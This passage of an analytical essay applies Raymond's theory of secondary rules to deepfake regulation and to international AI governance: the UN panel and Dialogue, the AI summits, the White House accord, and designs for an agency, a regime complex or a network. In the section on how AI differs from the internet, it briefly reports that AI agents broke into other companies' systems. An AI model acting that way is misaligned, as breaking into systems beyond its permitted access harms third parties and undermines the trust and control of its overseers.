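The error matters for anyone who takes Raymond's book seriously, because its UN case is about diplomats extending old law to new technology, and a binding treaty gives them a text to extend. The Budapest Convention, for example, requires its parties to make computer-related forgery a crime. A government could argue that this covers some deepfakes, such as a forged official order. A 1936 League of Nations convention also prohibited its parties from broadcasting incitement to war, or statements that would harm international understanding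 and that they should have known were false. Britain and France left it in the 1980s, so reviving it would be difficult. The study does not discuss whether any old rules could apply.

### Roles assigned before the crisis

The authors' own proposal draws on disaster planning. Emergency planners decide in advance who will do what when a tornado arrives, and the authors want governments to prepare for deepfakes in the same way, in addition to regulating the content itself.

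Community institutions, journalists, civil society groups, local opinion leaders and platform moderators would have roles agreed beforehand. When a crisis began, they would look for deepfakes circulating in the affected area and spread corrections through sources that people there already trusted. The plan would also include local response teams and education about AI. For conflicts between states, it would add diplomats, military and security officials, and international organisations that specialise in managing conflict.

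This looks much like Raymond's earlier proposal for the internet, the "responsibility to troubleshoot". In both, a ban is not enough, and people with the right skills need to know their jobs before something goes wrong. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the study does not cite Raymond's work on rule-making and is based on a theory of risk communication.

As a result, it says little about who would make the rules for these teams. Someone must have the power to declare an emergency, decide that a video is fake and hear complaints from people who say it is real. The rules that assign these powers are secondary rules, and they would matter a great deal here because a government that could label any embarrassing footage a deepfake during a disaster might use the power to hide its failures. The authors see a related danger for platforms, which may censor too much under political pressure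 or leave harmful fakes online for fear of seeming biased. But their plan has no procedure for settling such disputes.

The part about war is the least developed. In a flood, most people trust a local source, perhaps a mayor or a radio station. Two hostile governments may have no source they both trust, and each could suspect that the other's denial was part of the deception. A direct line for checking whether a message is genuine would probably help more than a public information campaign. The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents could be a starting point.

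Tsetsura and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their recommendations in a natural disaster. A test would not be especially hard to arrange, because emergency services already run exercises and could add a fake evacuation order to one to see how long a correction took to reach people.

The choice of countries is a bigger limitation. The authors chose the G7 and the EU because they considered these the first to regulate deepfakes. But China's rules on "deep synthesis", which require labels on such content, took effect in January 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. The sample also contains only fairly rich democracies, whereas Raymond's cyber research suggests that the positions of China and the undecided states often determine whether a global rule succeeds. The authors do recommend further work on countries including Brazil, Nigeria, South Korea and Viet Nam.

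### Changes in the law since 2024

The study appeared on 31 December 2025, more than a year after the authors gathered their documents, and they warned that it might be out of date, as parts of it were. They wrote that the United States had no federal law against the harms of deepfakes, but in May 2025 the Take It Down Act had made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including fake ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

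Several of the other documents had also changed or lapsed:

- Canada's Bill C-63 died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.
- Italy passed an AI law in September 2025. It provides for one to five years in prison for harming someone by spreading deceptive AI-altered images, video or audio of them without consent.
- A federal judge struck down California's AB 2655 in August 2025. It had required large platforms to remove or label deceptive deepfakes about elections.
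- California postponed SB 942, its law on labelling AI content, from January to August 2026.
- The EU's voluntary code on disinformation became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act in July 2025.

The British entries were partly wrong from the start. The study lists the Criminal Justice Bill as a proposal, but the bill had lapsed in May 2024 because of the general election. It also places Britain among countries with only proposed measures, although the Online Safety Act of 2023 had already made it an offence to share intimate deepfakes without consent. In June 2025 Parliament passed a further law against creating them.

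These new laws mostly protect individuals, often from sexual abuse, and none assigns anyone a role in a disaster or an international crisis. The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, the only document in the study that mentioned inciting conflict, expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

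## How well the theory fits today's AI institutions

Raymond's CV lists no study of the UN's new AI bodies, the international AI summits or the White House's 2026 agreement with AI companies. The conclusions below are inferences from the theory, and Raymond has not endorsed any of them.

The theory predicts that proposals are more likely to succeed when they follow a shared procedure, so it should work best where one exists. The three arrangements differ a lot in how much shared procedure they have.

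| | UN panel and Dialogue | AI summits | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Member states; two co-chairs choose each Dialogue's main topics | The host government | The White House and the companies, in private |
| Who decides, and how | The General Assembly, by consensus or by one vote per state | Each government, by signing or not | The president and six companies, by signing |
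| Firms and civil society | They speak and send papers but have no vote | They attend if the host invites them | The six firms are parties; civil society has no role |
| Who interprets or enforces | The co-chairs write a summary; nobody enforces it | Nobody | Auditors and board committees, with no fixed penalty |

### The UN talks, draft by draft

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to create an expert panel on AI and a dialogue on how to govern it. They left the details to talks led by Spain and Costa Rica.

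The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set out the options in February, after two rounds of consultation with governments and one with outside groups. These included a selection committee to oversee nominations to the panel, and a role for the panel in issuing early warnings about fast-moving technologies. The June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) omitted both ideas. Under that draft, the Secretary-General would recommend forty experts and the General Assembly would appoint them.

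This is roughly what the theory predicts. The Assembly often appoints people to UN bodies, and diplomats know how to judge a list balanced by region and gender. A selection committee would have needed its own members and rules. But governments also had an interest in dropping both ideas, which would have taken away some of their control over who sat on the panel and when it raised an alarm. They may have mainly wanted to keep that control and used familiar procedure as a respectable way to do it.

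Negotiators tightened the text over the summer. The June draft encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), requires them to. It also allows no more than two panel members of the same nationality or affiliation, so the United States and China can hold at most four of the forty seats between them. Yet they have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the panel's first report, which Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

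Negotiators took growing care to keep military AI out of the resolution. In June the draft mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The third revision added that the resolution did not cover military uses, and by 17 July the fourth had also excluded them from the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. That makes it hard to argue that a general mandate to study AI's risks covers autonomous weapons. This was skilled drafting, but a realist would also expect the exclusion, since states with advanced armed forces have good reason to keep independent experts away from them.

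The last big change was to have governments agree on what the talks had achieved. In June, the plan was for a chapter on AI in a later review of the Compact. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are to hold intergovernmental consultations on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into that review. Companies and civil society groups may contribute, but the agreement will be between governments. In the terms of Raymond's work with DeNardis, the process combines multistakeholder discussion with multilateral decision-making.

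### A late American objection

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its records. Most blocs could find something they wanted in it. Developing countries had pressed for help building their own capacity, and the final text had more on this than the June draft, including skills in high-performance computing. The EU had asked for a scientifically independent panel and a dialogue open to outside groups.

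At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. It lost 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could also have asked for a vote on AI, but did not.

The United States objected later, when the Dialogue was launched that September, and was the only country to do so, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts. In February 2026 it forced a vote on the panel's members and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Mexico and the main bloc of developing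 countries said they regretted that a vote had been called.

On Raymond's theory, states should contest a mandate while the Assembly is writing it. By February, other governments regarded the question as settled, and some criticised the American move as bad procedure. But the vote is weak evidence for the theory, because many states wanted the panel anyway and 72 of the UN's 193 members do not appear in the count. The United States may also have wanted to record its opposition for an audience at home, in which case losing did it no harm.

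Ukraine made a better-formed objection on the same day. It supported the panel but complained that the expert nominated by Russia managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest. The resolution itself required candidates to disclose such conflicts. The objection still failed because, under another rule, the Assembly voted on all forty names together and states had no separate vote on the nominee.

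### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. On either count, Tanner and colleagues are wrong that all 193 member states took part.

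Because the meeting could not adopt rules, influence came from choosing its topics and writing the summary. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, were responsible for both. Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

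The co-chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence", reproduced in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are closer to the governments' order. Two stress capacity, and a third is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes how civil society groups had asked for red lines in the summary, such as bans on biometric mass surveillance and on AI that enhances chemical or biological threats. None of the four areas contains a red line. This fits Raymond and DeNardis's warning that inviting more people to speak does not give them power.

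The co-chairs listed human rights, the remaining area, as a point of convergence, although EJIL: Talk! found no reference to them in the statements of the developing countries' bloc, Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all stressed them. The co-chairs had a basis for listing them because the 2025 resolution named human rights among the Dialogue's subjects. If the theory is right, agreed text should help in this way. Japan's omission also suggests that leaving out human rights is not always a sign of authoritarian multilateralism.

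The panel's mandate requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence.

### What would count against the theory

The theory is hard to refute with a single case because it allows for well-made proposals to fail. The fairest test would compare two proposals with similar content, one whose proposers followed the shared procedure and one whose proposers ignored it.

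The UN may soon provide a test of Raymond's theory. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and its co-chairs must seek common understandings. Suppose that governments rejected a text from the co-chairs, then adopted a similar one that the United States and China had written between themselves without the consultations. If hardly any government complained about how the text was made, that would count heavily against Raymond, because it would suggest that states care about who supports a proposal but very little about how it reaches them.

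Singapore has also proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Diplomats know framework conventions well from climate change, where states agreed on general duties first and negotiated details later. The theory implies that such a proposal is more likely to succeed than an unfamiliar instrument with the same content. American opposition could still defeat it, but that failure alone would be little evidence for or against the theory.

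### The summits

The AI summits have far fewer rules. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, followed by Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva is due to host the next in 2027. The series has no charter, fixed membership or voting rule. The host invites the guests and manages the drafting, and each government then decides whether to sign.

Hosts have used this freedom to change the summits' focus. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories and focused on safety, according to the American technology news site MeriTalk, while the Delhi text stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States refused to sign in Paris but joined more than 80 other countries in backing the Delhi text, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026).

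The declaration's content explains the American signature better than procedure does. At the same summit, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported. But signing carried few consequences, because no body can interpret the declaration or ask whether a signatory has kept to it. India's technology minister openly wanted as many signatures as possible. The summits avoided the fate of the exclusive cyber groups by letting more states in, but those states now sign a text that commits them to less.

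### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies promised to use independent auditors and to work to stop their systems from hacking others. Trump called the pact "morally binding".

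The White House's arrangement with AI companies began with promises and hardly any secondary rules, but some have followed. The White House's AI task force adopted a charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it agreed deadlines with the companies, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company must form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

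This barely counts as multistakeholder governance under Raymond and DeNardis's definition. Two classes of actor take part, the state and firms, but the rules dividing authority between them are very incomplete. Nobody outside a company clearly has the power to find it in breach. Trump has considered a ten-person board to police safety, which could provide that outside check if it had the power to rule on complaints.

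Outsiders have even less information about a separate federal scheme, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The administration kept the framework confidential, so outsiders can hardly argue that a company or agency has broken the scheme's procedures. A coalition letter from the American advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

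The theory is least useful here, although the accord may well affect the most advanced models sooner than anything the UN does. The White House had to persuade six companies, all subject to American law, rather than other governments.

### Is AI too different from the internet?

The announcement of Raymond's Geneva talk called AI governance a radical departure from internet governance. There are three good reasons for thinking so.

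One is the concentration of power. On the internet, every network depends on others, so even a small state or firm can disrupt others by cutting its connections. Raymond's responsibility to troubleshoot relies on this mutual dependence, and AI has much less of it. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as dependent on technology they neither develop nor fully control. When the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, several of its partners, which had little to withhold in return, sought reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

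The best reply is that the internet was once concentrated too. The US government kept a contract over ICANN's core functions until 2016 and gave it up partly because other governments disliked the arrangement. Some AI failures also travel over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and a duty to help repair such damage would be much like the one Raymond proposed. The reply is weaker for rules that would slow or restrict advanced models, because either of two governments can block an agreement and the others cannot make it accept one.

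Speed is a more obvious problem. The UN panel's report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have increased five- to sixteenfold in the sixteen months between the elements paper and the first Dialogue. A rule written for the systems of early 2025 would have been badly out of date before the delegates met.

Secondary rules are a partial answer to this, because they can let people revise a primary rule without starting again. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, the parties can decide by a two-thirds vote to tighten limits on chemicals already covered, without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty could let a technical body adjust its thresholds in the same way. But states would first have to agree on that procedure and on who could be trusted to use it.

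Trust is harder to build because AI has no equivalent of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Internet engineers had shared working habits and considerable authority before most governments took an interest. Much of the expertise on advanced AI is in the companies that any rules would restrain. Standards bodies work on AI, and in 2026 European ones approved a first standard to support the EU's AI Act, but they have far less standing than the task force.

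Under Raymond's theory, rule-making does not strictly require engineers, since diplomats can use the UN procedures they already share. The scientific panel could in time supply some of the missing authority, and its rules on affiliation and conflicts of interest are meant to help it earn that authority. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on procedures for handling evidence and disagreements, and to publish them. Doing so would probably help the panel's reputation more than another general statement about independence.

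### An agency, a regime complex or a network

Proposals for governing AI internationally mostly follow one of three designs. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect the most advanced projects. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment expect a regime complex, which is a set of overlapping bodies. *Global AI governance* (2024), by Huw Roberts and co-authors, recommends strengthening the weak regime complex that already exists, because rivalry between states makes a powerful new body unlikely. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), by Brookings scholars, argues for a distributed network whose members work on different problems and adjust as they learn.

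Thinking about secondary rules makes these designs easier to compare, because each one leaves a different procedural question open.

An AI agency would have to settle who sits on its board. The atomic agency's statute reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, which made the statute easier for the great powers to accept. An AI agency would probably need a similar rule for the United States and China, and the states left out would resent it. The atomic agency's statute took effect more than three years after Eisenhower proposed the agency, which would be a very long time in AI.

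A regime complex needs a way to settle conflicts between its parts. Without one, governments can take each issue to whichever forum suits them. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains, had 24 signatories by then. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI at the UN, won support from every G20 member that September for a non-binding framework of light regulation. Smaller states move between these forums too. Costa Rica co-led the UN talks, and El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue. Both joined Pax Silica in June.

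This competition need not be harmful unless the forums do the same job in different ways. Experts at a Brookings meeting in July worried that incompatible systems for reporting AI incidents would make it impossible to compare results across countries. A shared definition of an incident and a procedure for updating it would be a modest but useful start.

A network has to decide who may join and what happens when members disagree. One speaker at the same meeting thought the UN could coordinate the various bodies like the conductor of an orchestra. But those bodies would have to accept the UN's direction, and the United States has so far refused to do so on AI. A network could begin without American approval, but it would lack the government with the most influence over the leading companies.

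A strengthened regime complex looks the most achievable of the three designs, since states could build it mostly with procedures they already use. The theory cannot show that it would be the safest, because it provides no way to judge how much delay is worth accepting to win wider consent or how strict the limits on dangerous systems should be. All three designs would also require governments to change secondary rules, and Evers objected that Raymond does not explain how such changes happen.
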